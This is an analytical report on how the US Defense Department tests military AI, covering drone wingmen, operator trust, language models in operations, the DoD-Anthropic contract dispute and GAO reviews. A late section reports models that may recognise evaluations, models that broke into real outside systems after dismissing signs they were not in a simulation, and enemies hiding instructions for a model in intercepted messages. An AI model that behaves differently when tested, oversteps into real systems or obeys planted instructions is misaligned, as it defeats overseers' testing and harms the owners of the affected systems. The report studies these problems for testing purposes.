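| 17 June 2026: production contracts for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade | About ten months of flights by one type and eight by the other, four months with mission software, inert missiles, one operators' exercise and one crash |
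| September 2026: plan for at least 500 by 2032 | The same, plus one live missile, the exercise at Creech and further flights |

The target in the last row comes from *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). When the Air Force signed the production contracts in June, neither type of aircraft had fired a missile. The aircraft are meant to be controlled by fighter pilots from their own cockpits, but no announcement had yet described a pilot doing so.

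Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, explained why the Air Force moved quickly after the crash. He told Defense One, for *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026), that the response to the crash had justified the Air Force's choice "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". In other words, the Air Force would rather lose a prototype at a Californian airfield than send pilots to war without the aircraft, or with one whose faults had not been exposed in testing. Because no one is on board, it can take more risks in tests than it could with a crewed jet. Users can also discover needs during testing that were not in the specification.

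The opposing concern is that the Air Force may build a fleet around technology that is not ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered DoD's rapid acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Seven of eight such programmes still on the pathway had not yet matured those technologies. GAO recommended that programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The report does not assess the CCA individually, and GAO was mainly concerned that immature technology delays delivery, not that it makes weapons unsafe. GAO also favours delivering a basic product early and improving it in steps, which is close to what the Air Force says it is doing.

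Helfrich's exchange of one risk for another is good as long as the tests finish before the aircraft go to war. Otherwise, the Air Force has only postponed the operational risk. The June decision left some room to stop, because the first production order had to wait for the 2027 budget, in which the Air Force asked for $996.5 million. Helfrich said the production aircraft are "fundamentally the same" as the prototypes, so most of the airframe evidence carries over. He also said that the April crash did not influence the choice of General Atomics. That is defensible because engineers had found and fixed the fault, but a crash so early in an autopilot's use is also a reason to expect more faults.

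The larger uncertainty is the mission software, which the Air Force has not yet chosen. In June it gave Anduril, Collins and Shield AI six months to bring their programs as close as possible to the standard for first operational use. It will then keep one or two for another six months and name the main supplier by summer 2027. According to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets users' needs, and will take account of operators' feedback and performance in combat. These incentives are useful, but operators rarely see failures that happen once in a thousand missions, and performance in combat is known only after the aircraft has fought. Independent testers would have to look for such failures before then, and they can't finish until the winning program stops changing long enough to be tested.

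## Do pilots and operators trust AI to the right degree?

A fighter pilot who sends a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) ahead must keep deciding whether to check on it. The pilot's trust is calibrated if he or she checks often in situations where the aircraft often makes mistakes and rarely elsewhere. A pilot who relies on the aircraft too much will miss its mistakes, while one who relies on it too little wastes its good work and has less attention for the rest of the battle.

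Researchers call over-reliance "automation bias," a term DoD uses more broadly. Over-reliance includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Researchers call under-reliance "algorithm aversion," which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than human judgment.

In experiments, military personnel have deferred blindly to AI less than many critics feared. But most of these experiments used short tasks, and people are more likely to rely too much on an aid that is nearly always right.

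### How a better model can give a worse result

Suppose the vehicle-recognition model puts 1,000 boxes marked "tank" on a drone crew's screen. The old version gets 100 wrong. The crew checks every box and catches 80% of the errors. A new version gets only 40 wrong, but the crew has seen it succeed so often that they now check one box in four.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boxes | 100 | 40 |
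| Share of boxes the crew checks | 100% | 25% |
| Wrong boxes the crew catches | 80 | 8 |
| Wrong boxes the crew accepts | 20 | 32 |

The model makes 60% fewer errors than before, yet the crew accepts 60% more errors. To accept no more than it did before, the crew would have to check at least 62.5% of the boxes. Only about 3% of its checks now find a mistake, down from 8%, and it has other work to do, so checking less isn't simply laziness.

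The numbers are invented, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found the same effect. In that review, people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Testers who examined only the model would miss this effect and record the new version as an improvement.

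### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were too broad, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

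*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed to it.

The Tornado's crew died even though a person could have refused to fire. Human approval gave little protection because the system had mislabelled the aircraft, and the operators had a minute to question the label and no practice in doing so. It would be unfair to blame individual operators for this. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from organisational failures, in which procedures tell troops to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

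Under-reliance has killed more people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Teaching operators to doubt the computer, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have prevented this.

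### What researchers measure

| Measure | What researchers record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | How far users say they trust the system | People may act differently from how they answer |
| Takeovers | How often the pilot disengages the AI | A low count can mean a good AI or an inattentive pilot |
| Gaze | Time spent watching the AI and time spent on other tasks | A pilot can look at a problem without noticing it |
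| Physiological signals | Heart rate or pupil size, for example | They also change with stress and workload |
| Timed choices | Whether users accept advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong | The tasks are usually short and nobody is in danger |

Timed choices come closest to measuring calibration, because researchers can count both the bad advice people accepted and the good advice they rejected. The other measures indicate how much someone trusts the AI, but to judge whether that is the right amount, researchers also need to know how reliable the AI was in the same situation.

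Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust, but they can be a poor guide to behaviour. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a study at the Army's aeromedical laboratory in which 17 military aviators performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once. They could hand any of the tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Those who were generally inclined to trust technology also reported more trust in this automation, but neither rating predicted how much they used it.

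The aviators' use of the automation depended more on circumstances than on their stated trust. They handed over constantly changing tasks more readily, and they followed the automation's prompts more often when their workload was high. Using it improved their scores, although they did not feel less busy. The study had only 17 participants, so it could have missed a modest link between stated trust and use. Even so, post-flight questionnaires alone may be a poor guide to what pilots will do on their next flight.

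### Pilots who watched an AI fly

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) studied pilots' trust in AI as well as the dogfighting agents that later flew the X-62A. The University of Iowa put sensors in two-seat L-29 training jets to record where pilots looked and how their bodies responded. The AI was to handle the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then ran ACE, told The Next Web (2021) that researchers could compare how much a pilot looked out of the window to check on the AI and how much time the pilot spent managing the battle.

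*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports the main published experiment, in which nine pilots flew nine combat scenarios in real aircraft. The pilots did a mission manager's work while monitoring an agent that controlled their own jet. The researchers found three possible indicators of trust that they could compute during flight: disengagements, the share of attention pilots gave to checking the agent, and mental workload. They validated these against questionnaires, but left it to later work to determine whether the trust they measured was too high, too low or about right.

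DARPA followed this with a simulator event in January 2023 and planned flights on the X-62A to work on calibration. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment, which ACE partly funded, that tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention well during live combat manoeuvres. With the system, pilots did better at their other tasks, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more. This is promising, but more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. The agents' control of the aircraft was also simulated, so the flights could not show how a pilot reacts when a real agent makes a dangerous mistake.

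Pilots also learn trust from long experience. Test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, the automatic system that prevents crashes into the ground, depended partly on its designers getting rid of nuisance pull-ups. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, wanted the Air Force to gain such experience on a large scale, as makers of driverless cars do with a person supervising each car. He suggested fitting autonomy to whole squadrons of crewed aircraft and counting the flight hours per disengagement. He used an estimate that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles to prove itself as trustworthy as a human driver, but the Air Force had only one or two suitable test aircraft.

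More flying hours would help, but like all takeover counts, his measure would improve if pilots stopped paying attention as well as if the autonomy got better.

Supervising a CCA will be different again, because the pilot is in another aircraft. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* described a test in which a battle manager aboard an L-39 used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. A supervisor in another aircraft cannot feel the AI-controlled jet make an odd turn and may have only a screen to check, so the gaze patterns that ACE recorded in a shared cockpit may be a poor standard for CCA pilots.

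### Who follows bad advice?

Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

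With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but don't yet expect its mistakes.

The pattern is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because switching was right whenever the advice corrected a mistake. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, so many had good reason to want help.

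Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the researchers counted only rounds where the advice was wrong and adjusted for other differences, the figures were about 8% and 18%.

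They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice. The 702 participants each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 1,592, which suggests that it did not leave out the rounds in which the AI agreed.

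The finding on wrong advice is more reliable. The cadets' training may explain it, but the experiment can't prove that, partly because the public had answered three years before the cadets. More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the aid was an AI or a person. Users with well-calibrated trust should respond to test evidence this way, if the evidence is sound.

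In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from the AI than on information from human intelligence officers, especially if many bystanders might die. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this was a single study with clear limitations.

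These results are hard to reconcile with some accounts of the war in Gaza. A commenter on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) pointed to reports that Israeli operators had approved targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important decision was the commanders' choice of threshold, which experiments on individual operators do not measure.

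### What officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Paul Lushenko, of the Army War College, gave each officer nine descriptions of a hypothetical AI technology in a large war. He randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust in it, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

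| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers trusted the technology least when it killed the most civilians. They also trusted full autonomy less when its purpose was to carry out strikes. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries used it.

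Lushenko concluded that officers base their trust on a "tightly calibrated" set of considerations. His survey supports only the narrower conclusion that officers know which qualities should matter, because he told them how precise each technology was and how many civilians it killed. In a war, they would have to judge precision under pressure and might learn the number of civilian deaths only afterwards. Some answers were not calibrated to evidence at all. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

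In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can also approve technologies they do not trust. A commander's approval of a weapon is therefore weak evidence that the commander trusts it.

### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

The Israeli experiment offers the best evidence in favour of explanations. When participants saw more detail about the information behind a recommendation, they became as willing to approve strikes recommended by an AI as those recommended by a human, and they evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But greater willingness to approve strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified, and a persuasive explanation could also lead someone to approve a strike on the wrong target.

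An Army experiment with pilots gave a less favourable result. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (November 2025), reported on 24 Army aviators who did several simulated tasks at once. Automation could take over a task when the workload called for it. The sessions differed in whether a display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and in whether the aviators or the automation decided if a task would be handed over.

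The explanatory display increased the aviators' workload, reduced their understanding of the situation, and did not reliably increase their trust. Letting them choose when to hand a task to the automation helped them rely on it more appropriately and spend less time watching tasks it was already doing. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers and simple displays, with explanations available on demand.

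The two results are compatible. An analyst reviewing a proposed strike may have time to examine the sources behind it, while a pilot handling several tasks at once has to take attention from one of them to read an explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A second picture of the vehicle from another angle would probably help the drone crew more than a paragraph on why the model classified it as a tank.

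A confidence display helps only if its numbers are accurate. The 2021 missile detector showed 90% confidence but was usually wrong, so an operator who believed that figure would have been worse off than one who saw none. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reported that SoarTech, a contractor on ACE, tested an interface that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was. Testers would need to check such estimates in every condition where pilots might use them, just as they check the AI itself.

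### What DoD asks for

DoD's rules address several of the failures in the Patriot case. Directive 3000.09 requires controls that trained operators can understand, and Manual 5000.101 has testers assess whether users can predict the system and notice unexpected behaviour in time. Troops' trust is one of the tenets of DoD's 2022 plan for responsible AI, under which DoD aims to build that trust through education, training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring (as summarised in Mezzacappa et al., 2025). The plan's wording may change under Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum.

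*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a set of slides for DoD's developmental test office, proposes a checklist for programmes. The checklist includes whether end users helped to write the requirements and whether they have a way to report problems and correct the model. Both are worth checking early, but a programme could meet both conditions and still produce an aid that its users stop checking. DoD has no settled way to measure whether this happens, and it has asked companies for new tools to evaluate troops' trust, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*.

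The most direct test would be to plant errors during an exercise. Testers could make the model mislabel a few vehicles, then count how many wrong labels the crew accepts and how many right ones it rejects. The planted errors have to be rare, because a crew that expects one every few minutes will check more carefully than it would in war. Testers should also repeat the exercise after the crew has used the model for some months. Trainers could use the same method to give operators the practice with false alarms that the Patriot crew lacked.

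Updating a model makes it harder for crews to trust it to the right degree. A crew that knows the model performs poorly in snow may keep double-checking it there after an update has fixed the problem. The crew may also keep trusting it over desert, where the same update has made it worse. Each substantial update therefore calls for retraining the crew as well as retesting the model.

### From the laboratory to combat

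The studies with pilots are small. Highland and colleagues studied nine pilots, and PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a study of 13 pilots supervising four simulated CCAs. Even if all nine pilots in the ACE experiment had monitored the AI perfectly, the failure rate among pilots in general could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

The larger experiments do not recreate the long runs of correct advice after which people tend to stop checking. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and its advice was wrong in a large share of rounds. An operator in a long war might see an aid give the right answer hundreds of times before its first serious mistake. The low rates of automation bias among cadets are therefore weak evidence about an operator six months into a campaign. The survey also did not test whether people fail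 to act when the machine gives no alert.

Realistic simulations help with some of this. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through simulated decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did instead of asking what they would do. They found that people may give no weight to an AI aid's information, although most researchers assume they will at least consider it. But participants in a simulator don't fear for their lives, and the Patriot and Vincennes cases suggest that fear and haste can push a crew toward the computer's answer or away from it.

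Comparisons between designs are more likely to carry over to combat than error rates are. If pilots calibrate their reliance on the AI better when they choose the moment of handover, that may well hold in combat too, even if all pilots make more mistakes there. To estimate the error rates, the Air Force will need records from exercises and operations that show what the AI advised, what the operator did, and which of them was later found to be right.

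## What changes when the model is a general-purpose language model?

The vehicle-recognition model only marks tanks in pictures. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, produces text in response to text, so one model can summarise intelligence reports, draft a plan of attack and write computer code. DoD already uses such models in military operations, but its binding manual on testing AI does not yet cover them.

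### Why a language model is harder to test than a target recogniser

Suppose an intelligence officer gives a language model 40 reports about a building and asks whether the enemy uses it as a headquarters. The answer might be three paragraphs long and correct except for one invented detail. Someone who knows the subject has to read the answer to score it. At ten minutes per answer, the 2,995 trials needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 500 hours of reading, and the result would cover only this kind of question.

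The officer's wording also affects the answer. The officer could reasonably write "Does the enemy use this building as a headquarters?" or "List the evidence that the enemy uses this building as a headquarters", but the second invites a one-sided answer. Testers therefore have to try many wordings of each request. They also have to consider what an enemy might write, because an enemy who expects a model to read intercepted messages can hide instructions for it in them.

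The company that built the model usually does not disclose all the text it used for training, so testers can't rule out that the model has memorised answers to their questions.

The company also decides when to release a new version. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a Claude model doesn't change once it is on DoD's systems, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. That helps testers, because the model they tested is the one in use. But each replacement is a new system, and Secretary Hegseth's January memorandum asks for the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War). Testers can run thousands of automated prompts in that time, but they would struggle to complete 500 hours of expert reading for every important kind of question.

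Some language models can also act through software tools, for example by searching a database, sending a message or changing a target list. A model used this way is called an agent. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to prepare a strike proposal and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, about 18% of its proposals will contain at least one error. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but other mistakes carry over into later steps, so testers have to measure performance on the whole task instead of multiplying the scores for single steps.

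### Where DoD uses language models

DoD began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an April court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some kinds of intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. DoD's GenAI.mil platform is supposed to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading companies' models.

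The war with Iran brought these models closer to the use of force. Fox News reported that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. Just Security described AI as automating or advising on parts of the kill chain before and after weapons are fired. The reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in a day fit that description but don't specify what the model did. It might have summarised intelligence, ranked targets or drafted orders, each of which needs a different test.

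None of these accounts describes a language model that selected and attacked a target by itself. Just Security pointed out that it is unclear how Directive 3000.09 applies to agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander.

### What is public about their evaluation

Before DoD puts a new Claude model into operational use, DoD and the companies that host the model test its security and evaluate its answers. Testers send the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. The court's description comes from Anthropic's head of public sector business, but DoD also relied on it in its court filings.

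Comparing the model with people makes sense because the usual alternative to a language model is a busy staff officer who also makes mistakes. But the description includes no pass marks or error rates, and does not indicate whether any prompts were about targets. It is good evidence that DoD tests these models, but not that any model has passed a test on tasks close to the use of force.

Testers also have to count refusals, because a refusal could be as harmful as a wrong answer when a crew has only a minute to identify an aircraft. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice or negligence.

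DoD can demand more information when it buys a model. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 20 October gave DoD's buyers standard wording for asking vendors to document that their language models are truthful and politically neutral. Those documents won't show how often a model mistakes a school for a headquarters, but DoD could use the same method to require test results or a description of the training data.

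### The dispute between DoD and Anthropic

The January memorandum also gave DoD 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, which means that a supplier may not forbid a use that the law permits. DoD had made the same demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025. According to the district court's order, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. DoD had worked under those restrictions until then, and in July 2025 it had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

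Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that DoD makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

DoD held that a company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, DoD has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, so its objection was to the company's control over such decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested DoD could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. In combat, even a short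 delay could lead to deaths. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told DoD that the company had no objection to it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the general point that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system, commanders can't be certain what they will be able to do with it.

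On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He warned that DoD would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave DoD and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered DoD to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

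Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that he thought they were "very close". On 5 March DoD's chief information officer told DoD components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Other companies were more willing. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with DoD on the day of the ban, reportedly with a "safety layer" that Amodei, a competitor, dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

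### Two courts, two answers

DoD had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law that DoD used | A 2010 provision on suppliers to national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
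| First ruling | 26 March: blocked DoD's actions for the time being | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for DoD, by two votes to one |
| Latest known position | DoD's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was undecided on 20 November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The 2010 provision concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. DoD's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. DoD conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business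 with the company.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the military's judgement. In April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how DoD obtains vital AI during a war. In September, the majority held that DoD "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution.

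The two courts therefore disagree about more than the wording of two statutes. In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic cites this disagreement as one reason for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

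Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the case is reheard, the September ruling lets DoD exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling went against the wider bans. The government has not avoided Anthropic altogether, as the National Security Agency, part of DoD, reportedly began using the company's newer model, Mythos, in the spring.

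### Is it reliable, is it lawful, and who decides?

People on both sides of the dispute often ran three questions together.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to attack targets without human approval, which is a question for testers. Amodei's opinion is useful evidence because his company knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but he is an interested party. A company's judgment may be too cautious if it sells itself on safety, or too confident if it wants a contract. He was also judging the models of early 2026, which companies have since replaced.

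Lawyers can judge whether a use is lawful, but a lawful use can still be a bad one. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a supplier whose terms ban them is stricter than DoD's own rule. On surveillance, however, Anthropic's complaint was partly that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. If so, a promise to use a model only lawfully offers little protection against the surveillance the company fears.

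DoD has a stronger claim than a company to choose how it fights, because its leaders answer to the president and Congress and the company's executives do not. The company has an equally good claim to choose what it sells. Lin wrote that DoD is free to pick another supplier, and Thayer, who defends DoD's side, agrees that a company may decline the government's business. Ordinarily, the two would have stopped doing business with each other. The courts disagree about how far beyond that DoD may go.

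A person can consistently believe that Claude was not ready to control weapons in February 2026 and that DoD, not Anthropic, should have decided whether it was ready. Anyone who believes both should want DoD to have good evidence when it decides.

### What "any lawful use" leaves to DoD's own testing

The contract wording removes a supplier's limits but leaves in place the legal review, testing duties and senior approvals in Directive 3000.09. DoD does lose a warning about unsuitable uses, because Anthropic's usage policy covered applications for which the company thought Claude was "not ready". DoD can still ask a supplier for that information, but the standard wording does not require the supplier to give it.

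The old limits on DoD's use of Claude were weaker than either side's public statements might suggest. Anthropic could not see DoD's prompts, enforce its terms through the software, or shut down a model that DoD was running. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company probably would not have known. Presidential Memorandum 11 now makes it policy that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, so DoD can't count on a supplier to stop misuse.

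DoD's principle of reliability requires it to name a model's specific uses, which the phrase "any lawful use" does not do. DoD therefore has to list these uses itself, such as summarising reports about buildings or checking a strike plan for errors, and test the model on each one. It also needs a way to notice when staff use the model for anything not on the list. This problem hardly arises with a target recogniser, because staff can't ask it to do other tasks, such as planning a campaign.

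### When a model may recognise a test

All this makes tests before fielding more important, but they are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in service. Unlike a target recogniser, a language model can reason about whether its input comes from a tester. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release Anthropic model considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation.

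The finding weakens the statistical evidence from testing. Suppose testers run 2,995 cases without a failure, which would normally rule out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the model considers that it might be under evaluation in 96% of them, only about 120 cases show how it behaves otherwise. At the same confidence, 120 cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%, so the claim about the model's behaviour in war would be 25 times weaker. The finding does not prove that the model behaved differently when it considered that it might be under evaluation. It also comes from tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and a routine intelligence task may look less like a test.

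A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. An agent that helps with both exercises and operations could similarly treat a real strike as practice, and might then skip a check that it would otherwise have made.

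These findings also bear on DoD's argument in court, which by the summer was mainly that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version of Claude. Lin noted that the record did not explain why DoD's own tests would miss such behaviour. One possible explanation is that a model could behave well whenever it seems to be under test. But DoD conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and excluding Anthropic would not solve the problem because testers would face it with every other supplier's models too.

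Testers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests by running the same 1,000 cases twice, once with the word "exercise" in the instructions and once without. If the answers differ, results from exercises are a poor guide to operations. Matching answers are only mildly reassuring, because the model may have treated both runs as tests. Testers can also make tests more realistic by replacing invented countries and tidy documents with real past cases in the format that staff use, though a company's training data may include cases that became public.

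The most convincing evidence would come from running the model alongside staff during real operations without letting anyone act on its output. Analysts could later compare its answers with what turned out to be true. The trial would involve real reports, deadlines and enemy deception, so the model would have few cues to distinguish the trial from ordinary use. But the truth about a building may take months to emerge, and a model that DoD must field within 30 days of release would be in use long before the trial produced results.

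## Are the rules followed, and are there enough testers?

DoD leaves most testing decisions to the programmes that build its weapons. The rules therefore work only if those programmes follow them and independent testers have time to check. Most of the public evidence on both points comes from three reviews that GAO published between December 2025 and October 2026.

### Six tenets and ten projects

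In its October 2026 review, GAO examined how DoD applies six tenets from a memorandum that the deputy secretary of defense issued in May 2021. They turn the ethical principles of 2020 into work for the department:

- Governance: DoD and its components set up bodies and procedures to oversee AI.
- Warfighter trust: troops receive training, and testing includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users.
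- Product and acquisition life cycle: programmes manage the risks of AI from design onwards.
- Requirements validation: officials include responsible AI in what they require a system to do.
- Ecosystem: DoD cooperates with allies, companies and universities.
- Workforce: DoD recruits and trains people who can do all of this.

The tenets have less force than Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that the memorandum is "not a department instruction", although DoD has signalled that programmes should carry it out. A programme that ignores a tenet breaks no rule unless a binding document contains the same duty. In 2022 DoD divided the tenets into 64 lines of work, 29 of which were still unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

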